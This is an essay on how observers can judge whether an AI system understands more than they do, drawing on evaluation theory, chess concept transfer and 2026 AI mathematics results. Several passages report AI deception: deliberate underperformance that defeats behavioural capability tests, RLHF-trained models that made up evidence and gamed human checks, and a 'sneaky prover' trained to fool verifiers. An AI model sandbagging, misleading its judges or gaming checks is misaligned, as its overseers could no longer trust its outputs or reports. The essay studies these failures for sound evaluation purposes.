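In Mahran's worked example, each solution to a problem ends in a digit from 0 to 9, and its reasoning is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge reads only the final digit, so it can tell apart only ten kinds. In what he calls an echo test, the judge shows an agent each solution in turn and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from the solution it sent.

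- An agent that reads both the reasoning and the digit can always reply with a valid solution that ends in the same digit. It passes all 20 times.
- An agent that reads only the digit can send exactly the same replies, and it also passes all 20 times.
- An agent that mistakes every 8 for a 3 must give the same reply to both digits, so it fails on one of them.

A pass shows the judge that the agent can tell apart everything the judge can, but not whether the agent also reads the reasoning. Mahran proves that, in general, a pass establishes only a minimum for what the agent can tell apart, set by what the judge can tell apart. Working harder on the agent doesn't raise that minimum, but adding a second judge who reads the reasoning does.

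The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's reply depends only on what it can tell about the current input. It remembers nothing from earlier questions, and any random choice counts as part of the input.
- The evaluator tries every possible input, which is rarely feasible.
- The evaluator can grade the test, so whenever two inputs look the same to it, the same replies are acceptable for both.
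- Every input has at least one acceptable reply.
- An agent either can or can't tell two inputs apart, with nothing in between.

The last of these is doubtful for neural networks, which often distinguish things only partly or some of the time. The result also concerns discrimination, which is much less than understanding. For example, a program that copies its input back passes every echo test. Mahran shows only that discrimination is necessary, because an agent that can't tell apart two questions with no correct answer in common must get one of them wrong.

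Unlike Socrates' claim that only a doctor can test a doctor, Mahran's theorem doesn't rule out a weak observer testing a stronger agent, but it does mean that the observer needs an aid, such as an answer key, a proof checker or a wait until 2130. The colour-blind man's aid is his record of the coin tosses. He seems to be a counterexample to the theorem because he tests an ability he lacks. But if we count the record as part of what he can tell apart, he does distinguish the balls, and his friend's success shows only that the friend can do so too.

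An agent may also do badly on purpose. Mahran points out that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability must therefore assume that the system cooperated.

### Ranking agents by whether one can pass for the other

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposes a way to rank two agents that needs neither an answer key nor a list of questions. It extends the Turing test to any pair of agents, A and B:

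1. One copy of B acts as judge. It talks either to another copy of B or to A, with equal probability.
2. If the judge is talking to A, A has instructions to imitate B.
3. The judge says which of the two it was talking to.
4. A ranks at least as high as B if the judge is right no more than half the time, apart from a small allowance.

Mitropolsky argues that if B can't tell A from itself, then A can do everything B can do, at least as far as B can judge. A ranks strictly higher than B if B can't pass for A in the reverse game. This resembles the stricter rule for understanding a domain better.

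Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, using nine language models available in April 2026 and 2,160 conversations. They scored each model by its chance of winning a random game, either as judge or as imitator. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.77, and Ministral 8B, a small model, came last with 0.45. The order broadly agreed with established rankings, even though the method uses no prepared questions.

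It is less clear what the scores measure. The judges asked about subjects such as mathematics, science and logic in 62.6% of the conversations the team analysed, but they looked for signs of identity or style in 88.5%. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to ignore such signs, it caught Qwen3 32B's imitations in 7 of 25 conversations, compared with 24 of 25 before. Telling it to ask harder questions brought this back up to 15. So for at least some pairs, much of the difference the judge had noticed was in manner.

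A poor judge can also distort the ranking. GPT-5.4 rejected Gemini's imitations in 36 of 38 conversations but recognised another copy of itself in only 7 of 39, so it was right about 56% of the time overall. If the test allows a margin of ten percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, Gemini would count as indistinguishable from GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 almost always rejected it.

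The ranking can also be circular, as it is with KataGo and its adversary. At the strictest threshold, the relation was just under 60% transitive, so A often could not pass for C even though A passed for B and B passed for C. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the relation is transitive under certain conditions, but they don't claim that current language models meet those conditions.

The proposal also addresses a broader question than the criterion does. A mechanic who tried to pass for the driver would have to know about her children and holidays as well as her car, and if she caught him out, that would show nothing about who understands engines. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge who asks for a password that only its own copies know. They therefore tested a version in which the imitator first talks to a copy of its target. This helped some imitators and hurt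 others, apparently because the latter overdid what they had just learned.

The reverse game comes closer to what the criterion needs, provided the conversation stays on engines. In this game, the driver tries to pass for a mechanic, and the real mechanic asks the questions. The driver may not understand why her answers gave her away. But whoever arranged the games knows which conversations were hers, and doesn't need to know anything about engines to count how often the mechanic picked them out.

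## Is explaining or teaching the answer better evidence than giving it?

A mechanic can get a driver's car working by replacing a weak battery, but can also show her how to tell a weak battery from a corroded terminal. She can then try out that ability the next time a neighbour's car won't start. If she finds the fault, she has evidence that the mechanic taught her something real.

This suggests a stricter criterion, under which an agent shows that it understands more than the observer by teaching the observer to do something new in the domain. A pocket calculator fails this test, because its owner can use it for years without getting any better at multiplication.

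### Armstrong's exam

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong develops a version of this idea in *True understanding comes from passing exams*. He worries that an AI system could tell people the truth and leave them no wiser. It might correctly predict that some strategy will reduce cancer, without mentioning that nobody will be left alive to get it. Or it might report a relation between several proteins and conditions in the Earth's orbit, which would mean nothing to a layperson and little to an expert. So he proposes to reward the system for what a person can do after listening to it:

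1. An AI system, the teacher, studies evidence that the person hasn't seen and draws conclusions from it.
2. The teacher discusses these conclusions with the person.
3. The teacher leaves, and the person gets one yes-or-no question, chosen at random from a very long list.
4. If the person answers correctly, the teacher earns a reward.

If the list were short, the teacher could have the person memorise the answers. If the person memorises the answers to m of the N questions on the list and guesses the rest, the chance of a right answer is 1/2 + m / (2N). With 1,000 memorised answers and a million questions, the chance is 50.05%, hardly better than guessing. To reach 90%, the person would have to memorise 800,000 answers.

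A person who understands the subject doesn't face this limit. A car with 30 parts, each either working or not, can be in any of 2^30 states, more than a billion, and the exam could ask about any of them. A driver who has learned that the car starts when, and only when, the battery, the starter motor and the fuel pump all work can say in every case whether it will start.

But a driver could also do well on this exam by always answering no. If each part is as likely to work as not, the car starts in only one combination in eight, so this driver would be right 87.5% of the time. Armstrong's list therefore includes the opposite of every question, such as "will it fail to start?", so that half of the right answers are yes. A driver who remembered that the car rarely starts would still score 87.5%. To prevent that, Armstrong admits only questions for which yes and no are about equally likely, given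 the information available before the lesson.

A second AI system puts the questions into words the person can understand. It must not know the teacher's conclusions or hear the person talk, because otherwise it could include the answer in the question.

One reader of Armstrong's post objected that most of what the new evidence changes may not matter to people, so a person could answer well without understanding the few changes that do. In the cancer example, the exam reveals the omission only if it includes a question such as whether most people will still be alive in ten years.

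If the exam's answer key consists of the teacher's own conclusions, a person can pass by learning the teacher's mistakes. To judge the teacher, an observer needs answers from another source. The observer also needs to ask many questions, since one right answer may be a lucky guess.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas in its neural network that human players lacked, and to teach them to grandmasters. They assumed that the network represents each idea, or concept, as a pattern in its activity, and searched for such patterns as follows:

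1. They picked positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some worse lines that it had considered.
3. They searched for a list of weights, mostly zeros, that scored the network's activity at least as high on the preferred line as on the worse ones, at every move.

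The researchers minimised ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the weights v, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ. Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse one. If the activity were only three numbers, say (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) on the worse one, the weights (0, 1, 0) would satisfy the inequality, with scores of 5 and 3. For ideas about what to avoid, they reversed the inequality.

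The researchers filtered out concepts that were of no use for teaching. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on the others. They kept the concept only if this training helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

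The researchers then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The human students were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines of play, but without an explanation or a name for the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

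| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the same square. This weakened the position of Black's king and made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four.

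Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 3. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be about a 5.5% chance of at least 8 rises among the 10 changes. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern would give at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts.

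All four grandmasters received the lessons, so we can't tell how much they would have gained from practice alone. The researchers also acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They could have tested this by having other grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the AI student.

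Even if the grandmasters did learn new ideas, AlphaZero was only partly responsible. The researchers chose the positions, and the players worked out what the positions had in common. A grandmaster could learn the same way from the perfect lines in an endgame tablebase, as a student can from a textbook, and neither source understands anything. The better evidence that AlphaZero has general ideas is that the researchers could use a single pattern inside its network to select the positions for both the lesson and the test.

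Teaching that adapts to the student would be stronger evidence of understanding. If a mechanic notices that the driver is confusing two faults, and the mechanic invents an example to show the difference, the mechanic is much less likely to be repeating stored lessons.

### Following an argument and being impressed by it

Observers more often get an explanation than a course of lessons. Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can give a novice good reason to believe its conclusion.

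Justification is direct if the novice has good reason to accept the premises and to think they support the conclusion. For example, the mechanic connects a voltmeter, and the driver reads 11.4 volts. He shows her in the car's manual that a charged battery should give about 12.6, and she concludes the battery is low.

The novice's justification is indirect if he can't assess the mechanic's argument but infers from how the mechanic argues that the mechanic probably knows the subject and is therefore probably right. This is an inference to the best explanation, because superior knowledge would explain why the mechanic has an answer to every objection.

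But skill in debating may explain his performance just as well, as Levy objected. Because coaching can produce quick, smooth replies, Goldman considers them a much weaker sign of knowledge than rebuttals. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that a speaker's manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they did in the sophists' day and still do in adversarial courts.

A driver who was merely impressed has learned whom to call, but one who followed the direct argument can test another car with the voltmeter.

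### Explanations that win approval for wrong answers

Training can give a language model this kind of polish. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one that looks right, both get the same reward.

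*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward based on ratings of similar answers and another based on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people usually checked code.

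| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. After the model was trained with ratings of similar answers, people misjudged 58.5% of its answers, more than they would have by guessing at random.

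Both the original and the trained reading models made up evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were less likely to contradict themselves. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, so people relied more on the few tests they wrote themselves, which its faulty programs often passed. In one example, its program passed every test the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the judge's first test.

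When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from rewarding what people approve of, rather than from training itself. The models were small and are now old, and judges with more time might have caught more mistakes.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on British policy in text conversations that typically lasted about 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted their partners' opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

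Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Listeners seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

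These are correlations, and the conversations were about policy opinions, not questions with a known answer. But they are a good reason not to replace Armstrong's exam with a survey that asks people whether they have learned anything. De Regt's distinction between the feeling of understanding and understanding itself matters here, because someone can leave the conversation with the feeling while believing many false claims.

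### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train models to make their work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model in repeated rounds:

- a small verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct
- a helpful prover, which learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted
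- a sneaky prover, which learned to write incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier.

The sneaky prover's job was to find the verifier's weaknesses so that the verifier could learn to resist them. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. The training also made people better at judging the helpful prover's solutions under time pressure, although the models had trained against a small verifier and not against people.

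But the people in this experiment became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. In an interactive proof, soundness limits how often any prover can deceive the verifier. The people judging these solutions had no such protection, so a clear, well-organised solution was good evidence only if it came from the helpful prover. An observer who doesn't know how a model was trained can't assume that it is acting as a helpful prover.

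People may also be able to check a solution without being able to produce the next one. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could judge the solutions they were shown, while Armstrong's exam would test whether they could then answer new questions on their own.

### When failing to teach shows little

An agent that can't teach may still understand a great deal. The driver from the mountain pass can feel the tyres begin to slip, but her description of the feeling may not help anyone else notice it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't put into words. Goldman distinguishes violinists and billiards players from the intellectual experts he is mainly concerned with, but admits the boundary isn't sharp, because intellectual work also takes know-how. A mathematician, for example, may sense which approach to a problem will work long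 before she can say why.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network activity, although it had never seen a human game. The match with human concepts may be weaker in the parts of a network closest to its choice of move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may use ideas that people lack, or they may just drop information that the network no longer needs.

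Other truths may be beyond a particular observer. No mathematician can teach a dog calculus, but this isn't evidence that mathematicians don't understand calculus. A person might likewise lack the memory, the years or the kind of mind needed to follow an explanation that is clear to the agent. The agent might still be able to convince the person that it has the answer, as the prover in the graph test convinces the verifier without teaching it anything about the graphs.

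An observer who has learned nothing can look at how other students did. If the mechanic's apprentices regularly become good mechanics, the driver's failure to learn is probably due more to the driver or the length of the lesson than to any lack of understanding in the mechanic. In the AlphaZero study, an early version of the program learned all 13 concepts from examples, including the five on which the grandmasters' scores did not rise. The grandmasters may have learned some of those five as well, because a test of only four puzzles per concept before and after the lesson could miss an improvement. But the study provides no evidence about concepts that no student could learn, because the researchers had filtered them out.

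Sometimes a lesson fails because the agent's advantage didn't come from understanding. Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

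The AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Most of its advantage therefore seems to have come from how much it could write, which no teacher could have taught the debaters.

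## What do AI results that no person had obtained show?

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and said he had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about polynomial formulas that move every point in space to another point. It implies that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points end up in the same place. Someone who could never have found a counterexample can still check one by working out its determinant with ordinary algebra and confirming that two points end up in the same place.

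Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list this among several open problems that people solved with AI systems in 2026. Most of the solutions are much harder to check. Adamczewski and Bloom also cite a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that people hear about the successes but not the failures. They often don't know how much mathematicians helped either, or how much of a solution was already in print. To apply the criterion to such a result, an observer needs to ask:

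- Who checked the result, and how?
- What help and prior information did the system have?
- How many attempts failed?
- What does the success show about the rest of the domain?

### Sixty-eight problems that nobody had solved

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. In August 2026 it had 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. For a new benchmark, Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he thought were among the most difficult and interesting. He included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

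An AI system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access and no human guidance, but it could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program checked that each proof was valid and proved the exact statement the organisers had set.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

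One of the two, problem 126, is about how many prime numbers divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. For the set 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes that divide them are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000, though both bounds also involve an unknown constant.

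The other, problem 74, is about colouring the points of an infinite graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some graphs need infinitely many colours even though every finite piece would need only two if a few lines were removed. Astra proved that if the number of lines that may be removed grows slowly enough with the size of the piece, three colours are always enough for the whole graph.

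Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Counting all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
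| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts, on 56 other problems, all failed.

### What 2 out of 68 can show

People scored zero on these problems because Bloom chose only problems that nobody had solved. Choosing different problems can reverse the comparison. First Proof, another project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. The contributors to its second round had already solved all ten problems but had not published the proofs, so people scored 10 out of 10, while four AI systems between them earned a passing grade on seven. Neither result measures whether people or AI systems are better at mathematics in general.

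Astra's two successes still matter a lot, because luck can't explain them. A program that guessed "true" or "false" for each conjecture might be right about half the time, but it would not produce any proofs.

It is less clear that mathematicians *could not* have solved the two problems. Astra's proofs for problem 126 are short and use elementary methods, so a specialist with the right idea could probably have written one decades ago. The criterion is about what an observer can't do, and people may be able to solve a problem that they haven't yet solved. This is more likely when the problem is obscure than when many people have worked on it, and Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved earlier were obscure. He picked these 68 partly to avoid obscure problems.

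The criterion also requires reliability. Astra is reliable on problems 74 and 126, which it solved every time, but not across the whole list, where it solved two of 68 problems (2.9%). If the 68 were a random sample of similar problems, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 0.4% to 10%. Given another open problem of this kind and the same budget, Astra would probably fail.

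The 66 failures are not evidence in mathematicians' favour, since mathematicians had not solved those problems either. They are also weak evidence of what an AI system could do with a different set-up, since an attempt can fail because the proof is too laborious to write in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page written proof. A later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

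Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a release by OpenAI. So 12 problems that Astra had failed to solve in every attempt turned out to be solvable within three months.

A score of 2 to 0 is also weak evidence that Astra is better than any one of the other models. If two equally able models differ on only two problems, a given one solves both a quarter of the time. The repeated attempts on problem 74 are stronger evidence. Outside the benchmark run, Astra solved it in all five attempts, each for less than $300, while each of the other four models failed in its one attempt. If all nine attempts had been equally likely to succeed, there would have been a 1 in 126 chance that the four failures all came from the other models.

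### Why failures still matter when the proof is valid

A valid proof stays valid however many attempts failed before it, whereas a forecaster can make a lucky run look like skill by hiding a long series of failures. But an observer still needs to know about an AI system's failed proof attempts to estimate how likely it is to succeed next time, and at what cost. Astra's two successful attempts in the benchmark cost $465 together, while the whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 for each problem solved.

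On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. The company estimated that finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 of computation (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). As Willison (2026) noted, OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. If failures added the same proportion to the cost as in Epoch AI's test, the total would have been about 43 times as much, or $86,000.

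OpenAI published Lean proofs of the ten results, but SiliconANGLE (2026) noted the next day that none had been peer reviewed. Scientific American reported that experts who then read the paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that no one had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. The proofs may be valid, but the system had more recent work to build on than the announcement suggested.

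OpenAI had already made a worse mistake of this kind in October 2025, when one of its vice presidents, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions that he hadn't known about. This showed that GPT-5 could search the literature well, which is useful, but it had not done any mathematics that people couldn't do.

### What the five proofs contain

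The contents of a valid proof can help rule out some explanations of how the agent found it, but they don't show how it did. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962. It says that any graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points, provided that n is at least k. A tree is a connected graph in which no path leads back to its start without retracing a line.

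For k = 3 this is easy. The only tree with three points is two lines that share a point. More than n/2 lines have more than n ends, and there are only n points, so two lines must share one. The general case stayed open for more than 60 years. Bloom summarises Astra's proof, which counts the same thing in two ways:

1. Put the graph's n points in every possible order. For each order, count how many points have a line to the point that comes first.
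2. If the graph has m lines, these counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!. Each line has two ends, and once one end comes first, the other n − 1 points can follow in any order.
3. If the graph does not contain a certain tree with k points, the counts add up to at most (k − 2)n!. Astra proves this by induction, and it is the hard part.
4. So for such a graph 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which means m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. Any graph with more lines must contain the tree.

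Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. A program that simply tried strings of symbols would be unlikely to find it, which suggests that Astra can use the structure of a problem. Astra also doesn't seem to have been replaying stored answers, since it gave three different arguments across its six solutions to problem 74 and three across its four solutions to problem 126, although Adamczewski and Bloom say they have only looked at this superficially.

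They are also cautious about how new the ideas are. Many solutions to open problems combine known techniques, and even a famous problem can need only a small change that everyone had missed. Bloom thinks the proof of problem 571 is the most difficult of the five and that people will need time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

People may already be learning from the proofs. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two groups of members have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra showed that it can be a smaller fraction than any you name. While trying to understand Astra's argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural.

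These results all involve solving problems that somebody else posed. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can find a good question, which in much of mathematics is the harder part.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

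On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had found a case in which a smooth force, acting on a fluid initially at rest, produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. The official problem can be settled in any of four ways, and *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) explains that the result addresses the two that allow a smooth outside force. The result leaves open whether a fluid can do the same with no force acting on it.

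OpenAI's staff did a lot to steer the work. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of work for one agent. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computation cost several million dollars.

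The agents also built on published work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to create infinite speeds by adding up an endless series of well-behaved flows, but the force this required was not smooth, and making it smooth was the remaining step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. The agents completed a strategy that people had devised, but other mathematicians could read the same papers, so the published work gave the agents no information advantage over them.

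The origin of OpenAI's ideas is also disputed. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It later realised that the rumours were about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had actually solved a related problem with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished work. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. But it also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that a Lean proof can't show where the ideas came from.

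The agents used about 300 billion tokens (units of text) on all the problems they attempted, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Much of the rest went to other Millennium problems, but the September announcement contained no solution to any of those. The one success therefore does not show that the system could solve Millennium problems in general.

### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

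GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. OpenAI also published a 166-page paper for human readers. Soon after the announcement, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof by hand.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof and the paper do not match. In one place, the paper bounds an expression using four more derivatives of a function than the result has, whereas the closest Lean statement needs five. In another, the two give different bounds and reach them by different arguments.

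For example, Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to turn a proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They had deliberately written the proof with the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which give −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted Astra's proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

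The researchers accept that the Lean code proves the theorem but make no claim about whether the written proof is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's response that its models may have come up with two different proofs. An observer can therefore trust the theorem but can't yet assume that the paper correctly explains why it is true, which matters to anyone judging the system's understanding by its explanation.

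### What people have found in the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. A typical result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt. The Navier–Stokes effort required far more computation, so these results are harder to attribute to a huge search.

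Lean proofs cover about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers have only written arguments, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors.

One such error, a wrong sign, led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts a day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

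Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody has checked all the others. First Proof had at least two referees read each submission. At two reports each, the 722 manuscripts would need 1,444 reports. A random sample would be more practical. If referees checked 59 randomly chosen results that have no Lean proof and found no serious errors, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such results contain a serious error.

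Mathematicians' first verdicts vary. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era and matters even more than the Navier–Stokes result. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. But International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group advised OpenAI on how to publish the results and has not endorsed them.

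The success rate is hard to work out. Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but one group may cover several problems, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, because they are so specialised. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the model did generate some of the questions, the 4,000 are not a fair sample of open mathematics.

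Bloom's 68 problems are a better guide to what the unreleased model can do, because he chose them before anyone knew which ones it could solve. The October release solved many of the twelve or so that Astra had failed to solve. But OpenAI didn't work under Epoch AI's rules, and outsiders can't run the model. Sutherland told Scientific American that until outsiders can run it, people should treat claims about a single agent and a single prompt as unverified.

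Outsiders know even less about OpenAI's latest claim on a Millennium problem. On 26 October the company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It has not released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists will decide what to do with the proof, but says it first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct.

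### The mathematical cases compared

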